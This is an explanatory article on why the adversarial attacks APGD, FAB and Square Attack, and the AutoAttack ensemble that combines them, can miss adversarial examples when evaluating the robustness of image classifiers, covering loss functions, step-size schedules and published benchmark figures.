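# Why Square Attack, APGD and AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples in image classifiers

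## What does it show when an attack finds no adversarial example?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is a picture that the classifier gets wrong, although it differs only slightly from one the classifier gets right. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They produced such pictures for every network they studied, with changes that a person could hardly see.

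Researchers have since proposed many training methods meant to remove the weakness. In practice, they test whether a method has worked by attacking the network. An attack is a program that searches near a test image for an adversarial example, and the robustness score is the share of images for which it finds none. Most of this testing uses three attacks, APGD, FAB and Square Attack. AutoAttack, the standard test, runs them together with fixed settings. The reliability of the score depends on how well the attacks search.

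### What an attack searches for

CIFAR-10 is a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten classes, including aeroplane, cat and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest logit. For a photograph of a cat, the margin is the logit for "cat" minus the highest of the other nine logits. If "cat" gets 6.1 and the runner-up, "dog", gets 4.0, the classifier is correct and the margin is 2.1. The classifier mislabels the photograph once the margin drops below zero.

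The altered image must usually stay within a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within a distance epsilon of the original. In the l-infinity norm, distance means the largest change to any single number. With epsilon at 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10, each of the image's 3,072 numbers may change by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale that image files use for colour, and all of them may change at once. The l2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With an l2 radius of 0.5, an attacker can change one number by half its range, or change every number equally by about 2.3/255.

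Such limits assume that a change this small does not alter what the picture shows, so a changed answer is an error. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state this assumption in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* and concede that real attackers need not keep within any such limit. The limits are useful because they make robustness a well-defined question.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example for an image of class *y* as a valid image, with every number between 0 and 1, that lies within epsilon of the original and whose highest-scoring class is not *y*. Finding one then becomes a problem of minimising the margin over all valid images within epsilon. If the lowest margin is below zero, at least one adversarial example exists, and if it is above zero, there are none.

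Whether an adversarial example exists therefore depends on a single number, the minimum of the margin over the ball, and nobody knows how to find it for a large network with a reasonable amount of computation. Trying every input is infeasible because, even if each of the 3,072 numbers can take only the 17 values that an image file allows within 8 steps either way, the ball around the cat contains about 10^3780 pictures.

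### Searching with and without gradients

A white-box attack can read the network's weights, so it can compute a gradient: for each of the 3,072 numbers, how fast a chosen measure of error would change if that number moved a little. One backward pass through the network computes all 3,072 rates. APGD uses gradients, with one forward and one backward pass per step, according to *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced both APGD and AutoAttack. FAB, which looks for the nearest misclassified point, also uses gradients. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019).

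Square Attack is a score-based black-box attack. It uses no gradients, only the class scores returned for each input it submits. Each submission is called a query. At every step, the attack changes a square patch at a random position and keeps the change only if the margin falls. Each proposal therefore builds on the best input so far, unlike drawing random points in the ball.

AutoAttack combines APGD and FAB, which depend on the gradient being informative, with Square Attack, which does not. A network can therefore resist one kind of search and still be vulnerable to the other.

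### Proof in one direction only

When an attack succeeds, anyone can verify the result by measuring the input's distance from the original and running the classifier on it once, regardless of how the attack found it. A failed attack gives only the lowest margin it found, and the true minimum may be far lower, in a part of the ball that the attack never searched.

Croce and Hein evaluated some 50 published networks, including a CIFAR-10 network that classified 79.28% of unaltered test images correctly. With epsilon at 0.031, almost exactly 8/255, FAB found no adversarial examples for this network, so judged by FAB alone it was perfectly robust. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.44% under the same perturbation limit.

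Such tests try to measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which no adversarial example exists. An attack may fail on an image that is still vulnerable, so the measured figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and further attacks can only lower it. AutoAttack therefore runs four attacks, two of them versions of APGD, and counts an image as vulnerable if any of them succeeds. On a CIFAR-10 network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the individual attacks gave figures of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10%. The combined figure was lower, at 44.04%, because the attacks succeeded on partly different images.

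Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that an attack's estimate can only err towards making the network look safer, and that testing more images does not correct this error. Sampling error in an ordinary accuracy figure, by contrast, can fall on either side of the truth and shrinks as the test set grows. They call the gap between the true risk and the measured risk the network's obscurity to that attack. Nobody can compute the obscurity directly, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. For example, a defence called PixelDefend had 75% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in an earlier evaluation. Uesato and colleagues brought it below 10%, which showed that the earlier figure was too high by more than 65 percentage points.

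The upper bound can be arbitrarily loose, according to Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, and nothing in the attack's output reveals this. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal for this reason. To claim that a classifier is robust is to claim that no attack works, and a list of failed attacks does not prove that.

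A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a verifier, which tries to prove that a ball contains no adversarial example. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which it succeeds. This is only a lower bound because a verifier may fail to find a proof even when no adversarial example exists. Robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, accuracy under AutoAttack can never be lower than certified accuracy.

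When the accuracy under attack is close to the proved lower bound, few images remain undecided. Croce and Hein tested one such network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The network classified 9,838 of them correctly, and AutoAttack found adversarial examples for 442 of those, leaving 9,396, or 93.96% of the test set. The proved lower bound was 93.32%, or 9,332 images, so only 64 images were undecided. But this network had been built for verification, and for most large networks the proofs are infeasible or cover far fewer images. The undecided images can then be a large part of the test set, and a failed attack doesn't settle whether any of them have adversarial examples.

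### Three ways to be rare

When strong attacks find nothing, any remaining adversarial examples may be rare in one sense but not in another, because "rare" can mean three different things here.

Adversarial examples may fill only a tiny share of the perturbation ball. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved how tiny. Suppose that the boundary between two classes is flat near an image and lies at Euclidean distance *d* from it. Draw points uniformly from a ball of radius *r* around the image, with *r* at least as large as *d*. The share that lands on the wrong side is at most

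½ (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2),

where *n* is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, with *n* = 3,072 and a radius twice the distance to the boundary, this comes to less than one in 10^192. Random testing is useless against such odds. It struggles even with much better ones: a million random trials of a system that fails once in a billion have, as Carlini and colleagues calculate, just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure.

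Yet these examples can be very easy to find. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why using a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If each of the *n* inputs moves by epsilon in the direction that raises the score, the score changes by epsilon times *n* times the average size of a weight. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the change typically grows only with the square root of *n*. For 3,072 inputs with weights of similar size, the aligned change is about 55 times as large as a random one. A single gradient computation gives the right directions. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that ordinary networks are close enough to linear for this to work, and their one-step attack made one CIFAR-10 network misclassify 87% of test images.

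Sutton and colleagues compared gradient steps with random perturbations. They trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, computed one gradient per image, and tried 256 step lengths in that direction. In a typical pair, this fooled the network on about 90% of the test images it had classified correctly. They then gave each of the fooled images 2,000 random perturbations, up to twice as large as the gradient step that had worked. Only 0.17% of these images were misclassified under any of the perturbations. Two caveats apply, though neither removes the gap between gradient steps and random perturbations. The 90% is not comparable with a standard robustness score, because the steps could be up to ten times as long as an l2 radius of 0.5 allows and the networks weren't trained to resist attack. Real boundaries are also less simple than the theorem's. If the boundary were flat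 and at the measured distance, even 0.17% would be practically impossible, so it must curve or lie closer than the distance measured along the single gradient.

Some researchers estimate how often random noise would cause an error. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) does this by breaking the rare event into a series of more common ones, each closer to an error than the last, and multiplying the fractions of samples that pass each stage. The result can't be used to determine how long an attacker would need to find an error.

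How much a failed attack shows depends on how many starting points lead the search to an adversarial example. Attacks often begin at a random point in the ball, and a restart is a fresh run from a new one. Mosbach and colleagues used PGD, the forerunner of APGD, to attack an MNIST network trained with clean logit pairing, a method that regularises the logits. With epsilon at 0.3, one run of 200 steps left an accuracy of 29.1%, and 10,000 restarts per image lowered it to 4.1%. The single run had therefore missed adversarial examples for roughly a quarter of the images, and for some images only a few starting points led to one. How rare such starting points are depends on both the network and the attack. Another attack, or the same one with a different step size, may find the same example from almost anywhere in the ball.

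Similar results from many restarts are some evidence, but not proof, that an attack has not missed an adversarial example. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that gradient methods would not find points with much higher loss, but granted that isolated ones might exist.

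Finally, adversarial examples may be rare in the sense that few test images have one. Robust accuracy measures only this kind of rarity, which does not depend on how hard the examples are to find. For the network with clean logit pairing, about 95% of test images had an adversarial example within the ball, but a single run of PGD with default settings found one for only 36% of test images.

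## How do APGD and FAB search with gradients?

APGD is a refinement of projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry and colleagues made the usual way of testing image classifiers. PGD uses a loss, a number that rises as the classifier's scores move away from the correct answer. Starting from a random point in the perturbation ball, the attack computes the gradient of the loss and moves the image a short way in a direction that raises the loss. In the l-infinity norm, each of the image's 3,072 numbers moves by the same fixed step, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. In the l2 norm, the attack scales the gradient to a fixed length and moves the image along it.

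A step can move the image outside the ball, so PGD then moves it to the nearest permitted point, which is the projection in its name. Suppose a colour value starts at 100 on the 0 to 255 scale and may range from 92 to 108. With a step size of 2, four upward steps bring it to 108, and the projection keeps it there while the gradient points upwards.

PGD's user has to choose a step size, and no single value works best for every network. Croce and Hein tested several step sizes, each with 100 iterations and five restarts. On one CIFAR-10 network, a step of a tenth of epsilon reduced accuracy to 44.45%, while a step of twice epsilon reduced it only to 48.83%. On another network, the larger step was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 4.39%, compared with 17.04% for the smaller step. An evaluator who tried only the smaller step would have overstated the second network's robustness by more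 than 12 percentage points.

A fixed step size also does not adapt to the progress of the search. The loss typically climbs for a few iterations and then levels off, but PGD keeps the same step size however many iterations remain. Running more iterations therefore does not necessarily make the attack stronger.

### How APGD sets its step size

APGD, short for Auto-PGD, starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls. The user sets only the number of iterations.

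The first step is twice epsilon, or 16/255 when epsilon is 8/255. That is the full width of the ball, so wherever a colour value starts, the first step takes it to its upper or lower limit. Later updates include momentum, which carries over part of the previous move. If *x* is the current image and *z* is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach, the next image is

*x* + 0.75 (*z* − *x*) + 0.25 (*x* − previous image),

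projected back into the ball if necessary.

APGD determines at fixed checkpoints whether to halve its step size. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations, and each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. For 100 iterations, the checkpoints are at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

APGD halves the step at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds:

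- Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At iteration 22, this means fewer than 17 of the 22 updates.
- The step stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects searches that cycle without making progress. If the loss rises on three updates and the fourth cancels those gains, 75% of the updates are successful but the loss is back where it started.

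After halving its step size, APGD continues from the point with the highest loss found so far. By iteration 93, it may have halved the step up to seven times, from 16/255 to as little as 0.125/255. The search therefore starts with large steps across the ball and ends with small ones around its best point. Because the checkpoints are fractions of the total number of iterations, a run of 1,000 iterations keeps its first step size for 220 of them. Its loss rises more slowly at first than in a short run but ends higher.

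Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and with three step sizes, on 43 networks trained to resist l-infinity attacks. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with the cross-entropy loss, and on 35 with the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR), a loss they introduced. This is a demanding comparison, because the best version of PGD differs between networks and an evaluator would not know in advance which one to use. APGD's average gain over the best single version of PGD was modest. With cross-entropy, that version reduced average accuracy to 54.84% and APGD reduced it to 54.00%. With DLR, the figures were 50.47% and 48.53%.

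PGD beat APGD mostly when it used the largest step, twice epsilon, on networks whose gradients guide the search poorly. Croce and Hein suggest that PGD with such a large step works as a kind of informed random search. APGD loses this advantage when it shortens its steps.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, also found a small but consistent advantage for APGD. On a CIFAR-10 network, 500 iterations of PGD succeeded on 56.55% of test images, and ten APGD runs of 50 iterations succeeded on 57.28%. PGD succeeded where APGD failed on fewer than 0.03% of the images. APGD did poorly in their tests with 20 iterations or fewer, but they split those iterations among five restarts. With 20 iterations, each run had only four steps, too few for a method that begins by exploring.

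An attack's success depends on its code as well as its algorithm. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of attack implementations, lists a success rate of 100% for the original APGD code and 5.2% for the version in the TorchAttacks library. The TorchAttacks version made one forward pass and no backward pass, so it never computed a gradient.

### Cross-entropy and the Difference of Logits Ratio

An attack's results also depend on the loss it maximizes. PGD normally uses cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers are trained to reduce. Each class's probability is *e* raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability.

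The photograph of a cat in the earlier example has a logit of 6.1 for "cat" and 4.0 for "dog". If the logits are 2.1 for "frog", 1.1 for "deer" and 0 for the other six classes, the probabilities are 86.1% for "cat" and 10.5% for "dog", and the loss is 0.149. The gradient of this loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the ten logits. The weight of each wrong class is its probability, and the weight of the correct class is minus the total probability of the wrong classes. The weights are −0.139 for "cat", 0.105 for "dog" and 0.016 for "frog", so a step mainly lowers the "cat" logit and raises the "dog" logit.

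A higher cross-entropy does not always mean that the image is closer to being misclassified. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, and an error requires some other class to overtake it. Liu and colleagues give an example with two altered versions of the same CIFAR-10 image, both within 8/255 of the original:

| | Correct class | Strongest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Result |
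|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | still correct |
| Version 2 | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | misclassified |

Maximising cross-entropy leads an attack to version 1, where the remaining probability is spread over many wrong classes and none of them is more probable than the correct class. For each of three networks, Liu and colleagues found between 173 and 215 test images on which PGD failed but another attack succeeded. On average, PGD's failed attempts had higher cross-entropy than the other attack's successful ones.

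Cross-entropy also depends on the scale of the logits, which has no effect on the classifier's decisions. Multiplying all ten logits by 10 leaves the ranking of the classes the same for every input, so the adversarial examples stay the same too. But the probability of "dog" falls from 0.105 to about 8 × 10^-10. In single precision, the number format that networks commonly use, the probability of "cat" rounds to exactly 1, and its weight in the gradient becomes zero. If the original logits are multiplied by 100, the probability of "dog" should be about 10^-91, but single precision has no positive numbers below about 10^-45, so every weight becomes zero, and so does the whole gradient. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would work as well as a large one, but zero has no sign, and the attack stays where it is.

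Croce and Hein designed the Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR, to avoid this. It is

DLR = −(correct logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

The numerator is the margin. For the cat, DLR is −2.1/4.0, or −0.525. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −210/400, which is the same value, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change DLR either. DLR is between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong. It also ranks the two images in the table correctly, since the logits that Liu and colleagues report give −0.36 for version 1 and 0.13 for version 2.

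DLR also has a weakness, because it can rise without any progress towards an error. If the logit for "frog" fell from 2.1 to 1.1, the denominator would grow to 5.0 and DLR would rise from −0.525 to −0.42, but the margin would still be 2.1. An attack can avoid this by maximizing the negative of the margin, known as the CW loss. This loss has no exponentials or denominator, but it scales with the logits.

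The evidence is mixed on whether the CW or DLR loss is better. In Croce and Hein's tests, the CW loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better, so they judged DLR the safer choice. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD for 100 iterations on 15 CIFAR-10 networks with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. The CW loss gave lower accuracy than DLR on all 15, though by less than a point on 13. Cross-entropy beat both on three.

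One of the 15 has logits on an unfavourable scale. It classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. PGD reduced this accuracy only to 79.12% with cross-entropy, but to 45.10% with DLR and 40.07% with the CW loss. When Yu and colleagues rescaled the logits, cross-entropy reduced it to 40.12%, close to AutoAttack's 39.77%. Before each step, their method multiplies the logits by a factor that makes the most important part of the gradient as large as possible compared with the rounding error.

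Yu and colleagues attribute the failures of cross-entropy to rounding, which clearly explains the failure on this network. Their method also gained one to three points on most of the other networks, but rounding is a less certain explanation there. Rescaling the logits changes the relative weights of the wrong classes, so it would change the search direction even in exact arithmetic. Rescaling also doesn't solve every problem, since one network's accuracy was 47.05% under rescaled cross-entropy and 39.76% under AutoAttack.

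### Aiming at one class at a time

The attacks described so far are untargeted. They succeed with any wrong class, and they push mainly towards the one that currently has the highest logit. For the cat image, that is "dog". Perhaps "dog" can never overtake "cat" within the ball, but "frog" can, even though it starts lower. A targeted attack picks one wrong class at the start, tries to raise its logit above that of the correct class, and then repeats the search with other classes.

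The DLR formula needs a different denominator for this. If "frog" is the target and also has the third-highest logit, the original denominator equals the numerator, and the loss stays at −1 whatever the attack does. Croce and Hein therefore use the average of the third and fourth logits:

Targeted DLR = −(correct logit − target logit) / (highest logit − average of the third- and fourth-highest logits).

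For the cat, the denominator is 6.1 − 1.6, or 4.5. The loss is −0.467 with "dog" as the target and −0.889 with "frog". The formula requires at least four classes, and the untargeted DLR requires at least three. Neither works for a two-class classifier, such as one that separates benign from malignant, so its evaluator needs another loss.

Targeted APGD reduced accuracy more than untargeted APGD with DLR on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs, here in 1,000 classes). The largest difference was on a CIFAR-10 network, where accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. Some of the advantage may come from extra computation, because Croce and Hein ran the targeted attack nine times, once for each of nine classes, and the untargeted attack five times. On MNIST, the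 untargeted attack did better on six of nine networks.

Nine runs take a lot of computation, and a method that needs less comes close to matching them. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity combined the two losses in a single untargeted attack. Their Variant A computes the initial gradient with cross-entropy and uses DLR from then on. On an ordinary, non-random network, cross-entropy therefore determines only the direction of the first step. However, that step moves nearly every colour value to one of its limits, so it determines where in the ball the DLR search begins.

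Variant A+ adds a few steps before the main DLR search. These push the image away from an unlikely class, the one the network currently ranks tenth. Once the choice of class stabilizes, the attack switches to ordinary DLR.

Four networks of the same design had the following accuracies under each attack, with perturbations of up to 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. The untargeted attacks each ran once for 100 steps.

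| Test images | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Variant A | Variant A+ | Targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 68.27% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
| TinyImageNet | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 31.28% |

On the CIFAR-10 network, Variant A+ took 275 seconds, while targeted APGD took 1,938. Variant A+ came within 0.2 points of targeted APGD on all but one of the 12 networks that Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested. The exception was the SVHN network, where the difference was 0.7 points. The order of the losses matters. Starting with DLR and then switching to cross-entropy left 69.55% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network, a worse result than using DLR alone. All 12 networks were trained to be robust, and ordinary gradient attacks work reasonably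 well on them, so the results don't show that Variant A+ could replace targeted APGD on a network where gradients are less reliable.

### How FAB finds the nearest boundary

FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, searches for the misclassified point nearest to the original image, rather than increasing a loss inside a ball of fixed size. The evaluator then checks whether the distance to the point it finds is within epsilon, so a single run gives a result for every value of epsilon.

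*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* describes FAB's procedure. The decision boundary between "cat" and "dog" is the set of inputs where the two logits are equal. In a deep network this surface is curved, but FAB treats the logits as linear around the current point, so the boundary becomes a flat plane. The distance to the plane is then the difference between the two logits divided by the size of the gradient of that difference. When distance is measured in the l-infinity norm, that size is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

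Suppose this sum is 60 for "dog" and 160 for "frog". The estimated distance to "dog" is then 2.1/60 = 0.035 (about 8.9/255), and the estimated distance to "frog" is 4.0/160 = 0.025 (about 6.4/255). So FAB moves toward "frog", although "dog" has the higher logit.

Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. FAB finds the point on the chosen plane nearest to the current image, and also the point on it nearest to the original image. Both must be valid images, with every number between 0 and 1.
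2. It moves to a weighted average of the two points. The original image's point has a weight of at most 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, enough to keep the search from drifting away. FAB also overshoots by 5%, because the true boundary may lie slightly beyond the plane.
3. If the classifier gets the new image wrong, FAB records it if it is the closest error so far. It then goes 10% of the way back towards the original image and continues from there.

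The step back lets FAB keep finding errors closer to the original image, whereas DeepFool, an older attack that also uses flat approximations, stops at the first error it finds. After its last iteration, FAB tries three more times to find a closer error on the straight line between its best result and the original image.

Multiplying all the logits by a constant multiplies both the difference between two logits and its gradient, so the estimated distance stays the same. Croce and Hein tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with very large logits. PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 90.2% with either of two step sizes. After they divided the logits by a million, PGD reduced accuracy to 12.9% with the smaller step and 2.5% with the larger. FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% on the original network.

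On networks without such a problem, FAB and PGD perform more similarly. Croce and Hein gave both attacks 100 restarts on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with five values of epsilon for each. In the l-infinity norm, the average accuracy was 45.47% under FAB and 46.07% under PGD. However, FAB's largest gap in accuracy from the best attack was 17.1 points, compared with 10.7 for PGD. On a smaller version of ImageNet, PGD gave the lowest accuracy in 13 of 15 cases and FAB in three, counting ties.

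The untargeted version of FAB needs a gradient for every class because it compares the distances to all the boundaries. In principle, a single backward pass can provide them, but the time and memory needed grow with the number of classes. In one set of *AttackBench* results, the original FAB code made 317 forward passes and 1,573 backward passes. That is almost five backward passes per forward pass, as one would expect if the code ran two forward passes per iteration and a separate backward pass for each of ten classes.

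With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this is impractical. Targeted FAB considers only the boundary between the correct class and one chosen wrong class, so it needs one gradient per iteration, but it counts any misclassification as a success. It also tends to work better. With nine target classes, it reduced accuracy more than the untargeted version on 29 of the 32 non-MNIST networks for which Croce and Hein list both, and matched it on two. On MNIST it usually did worse, but Croce and Hein still chose it for AutoAttack because Square Attack is stronger than either version there.

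### When local slopes lead to an error

APGD and FAB both use the gradients at the current point to choose the next step. APGD relies on uphill steps on the loss eventually leading to a misclassification, while FAB relies on the gradients to predict roughly where the decision boundary lies. Better losses and step sizes help when useful gradients exist but the attack computes or follows them badly.

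Even accurate gradients lead an attack only to a nearby peak of the loss. Mądry and colleagues found many peaks within a single ball, about as far apart as randomly chosen points. The loss dipped along the straight line between two peaks, so an attack at one peak would first have to lower the loss to reach the other. This did little to weaken attacks on their networks, because the peaks were of similar height.

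On some other networks, the slopes do not lead to a useful peak. FAB found no adversarial examples on one such network, while Square Attack cut its accuracy to 20.44%. That network computes a function with sudden jumps, and the slope on one side of a jump gives no information about the scores on the other side.

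## How does Square Attack search without gradients?

Square Attack is a form of random search that uses only the classifier's scores before and after a change, so a sudden jump in the scores doesn't necessarily stop it. At each step, it adds a random change *δ* to the current image *x*, then applies *P*, which moves the result to the nearest permitted point. It keeps whichever of *x* and *P*(*x* + *δ*) has the lower margin.

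The success of a random search depends mostly on how it draws *δ*. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares of a single colour because independent changes to all the values would largely cancel out. The squares start large and shrink during the search.

### One run in the l-infinity norm

The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each of the 32 columns, it raises or lowers all the red values by epsilon, and does the same for green and blue with separate random signs. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes because earlier experiments had found convolutional networks sensitive to such patterns. If the striped image does not already fool the classifier, the attack repeats these steps:

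1. It takes the current side length from a fixed schedule and places a square of that size at a random position.
2. It draws one random sign for each colour channel. Every red value in the square becomes the original value plus or minus epsilon, depending on the sign for red, and likewise for green and blue. This gives eight possible colours.
3. It clips any value below 0 or above 1.
4. It submits the new image to the classifier and keeps it only if the margin has fallen. The run ends when the classifier makes an error or the queries run out.

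With epsilon at 8/255, an original red value of 100 on the 0 to 255 scale becomes 92 or 108, and an original value of 3 becomes 0 or 11. The code in the TorchAttacks library does this by adding or subtracting twice epsilon and then clipping the result to the ball. A new square therefore overwrites earlier squares wherever it overlaps them.

The library's code also never places a square on any pixel in the bottom row or rightmost column, so these 63 of the 1,024 pixels keep their initial stripes for the whole run.

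Square Attack submits only images in which every value is at its upper or lower limit, which are the corners of the ball. There are at most 2^3072 of them, or about 10^925, compared with about 10^3780 images in the whole ball. This restriction doesn't weaken the attack on a linear model, because the lowest margin in the ball is always at a corner. An older black-box method, the Parsimonious attack, has the same restriction, and *Superpixel Attack* (2025) justifies it on the grounds that attacks mostly succeed even at the limits. But if all the adversarial examples for an image needed some values to change by less than epsilon, Square Attack would miss them however many queries or restarts it had.

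The l2 version limits the total length of the change across the image, with no separate limit for each value. It starts with a grid of small tiles, each containing a patch of raised values next to a patch of lowered values. Each patch is strongest at its center. At each step, the attack picks two windows at random, erases the change in one, and uses the freed length to strengthen the change in the other by adding a new pair of patches. The rule for keeping a change is the same.

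### How the squares shrink

The user sets the share of the image's pixels that each of the first squares covers. AutoAttack sets it to 0.8, or about 819 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. The square's side is the square root of this number, which rounds to 29 pixels. Each time the schedule halves the share, the side shrinks by a factor of about 1.4.

*Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) lists the points at which the original schedule halves the share: 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the query budget. Over 5,000 queries, these eight halvings would reduce the square's side from 29 pixels to 2. However, AutoAttack uses the halving points for 10,000 queries but stops after 5,000, as Croce and Hein state in their appendix. It never reaches the last two halvings, so the side would end at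 4 pixels.

The code has one more halving, at step 500, so the final side is 3. The table shows the steps at which the TorchAttacks code uses each size, with and without adjustment to a budget of 5,000 queries. Step numbers start at 0.

| Side in pixels | AutoAttack's setting | Adjusted to 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0–10 | 0–5 |
| 20 | 11–50 | 6–25 |
| 14 | 51–200 | 26–100 |
| 10 | 201–500 | 101–250 |
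| 7 | 501–1,000 | 251–500 |
| 5 | 1,001–2,000 | 501–1,000 |
| 4 | 2,001–4,000 | 1,001–2,000 |
| 3 | 4,001–4,999 | 2,001–3,000 |
| 2 | never | 3,001–4,000 |
| 1 | never | 4,001–4,999 |

AutoAttack therefore never changes a single pixel, or even a 2-by-2 square, on its own. It probably misses some adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 as a result. Yatsura and colleagues ran AutoAttack's schedule and the original one for 5,000 queries each on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy fell to 53.6% with AutoAttack's schedule and 50.8% with the original on one robust network, and to 58.5% and 57.3% on another. The original schedule also started with smaller squares in this comparison, covering 30% of the image, so the adjustment to the budget may not explain the whole difference. In the l2 norm, AutoAttack's schedule was stronger by about one percentage point on both networks they list.

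### Why squares of one colour work

Most image classifiers are convolutional networks. Their first layer slides small filters over the image, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the values in a window of, for example, 3 by 3 pixels. Suppose an attack may change 49 pixels. If they form a 7-by-7 square, they completely cover the filter's window at 25 positions. If they are scattered over a large image, most windows contain at most one of them. If they form a strip in a single row, they don't completely cover any window. Among rectangles with a given number of pixels, a square completely covers the most windows.

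The single colour matters when the filter's nine weights for a colour channel mostly have the same sign. The effects of shifting all nine pixels in the same direction then add up, whereas many of them would cancel if each pixel shifted in a random direction.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on a normally trained ImageNet network, using 1,000 images, an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. All four versions below began with stripes.

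| Pixels changed at each step | Random signs | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | one per value | 401 |
| Scattered | one per channel | 339 |
| Square | one per value | 153 |
| Square | one per channel | 73 |

Grouping the pixels into a square reduced the number of queries the most, and using one sign per channel then halved it again. Starting with stripes helped less. When the final version instead started with an independent random sign for every value, it needed 91 queries on average.

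All of these versions fooled the network on every image, so the experiment compares their speed but does not show which would find the most adversarial examples on a network where many searches fail. A preference for certain shapes that saves queries on easy images could make a search miss adversarial examples with other shapes.

### What the convergence result guarantees

Andriushchenko and colleagues also proved a convergence result, for a variant in which every value inside the square gets its own random sign. The variant minimises a function *g* over all possible inputs, with no perturbation ball to stay inside. The function must be bounded below and smooth, meaning that its gradient does not change abruptly from one point to the next. If a run has *T* steps and their size is proportional to 1/√*T*, then

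min over *t* of E‖∇*g*(*x_t*)‖ ≤ *C*/√*T*,

where *x_t* is the image at step *t*, E is the average over the random draws and *C* is a constant. In other words, with enough steps the search comes as close as desired to a critical point, where the slope is zero in every direction.

Convergence to a critical point does not mean that the search will find an adversarial example, because the point may not be the global minimum. It can be a local minimum, where the margin is still positive although an adversarial example exists elsewhere, or a saddle point, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others.

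The theorem does not cover the attack that AutoAttack runs either. That attack must stay inside a ball, and its margin has kinks where the runner-up class changes. The proof also requires random changes that on average have some component along every possible direction, but the attack's squares use one sign per channel and do not meet this condition. For example, a checkerboard direction raises and lowers neighbouring pixels alternately. A uniform 2-by-2 square moves two pixels with the pattern and two against it, so its component in that direction is zero.

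### When an adversarial example needs a fine pattern

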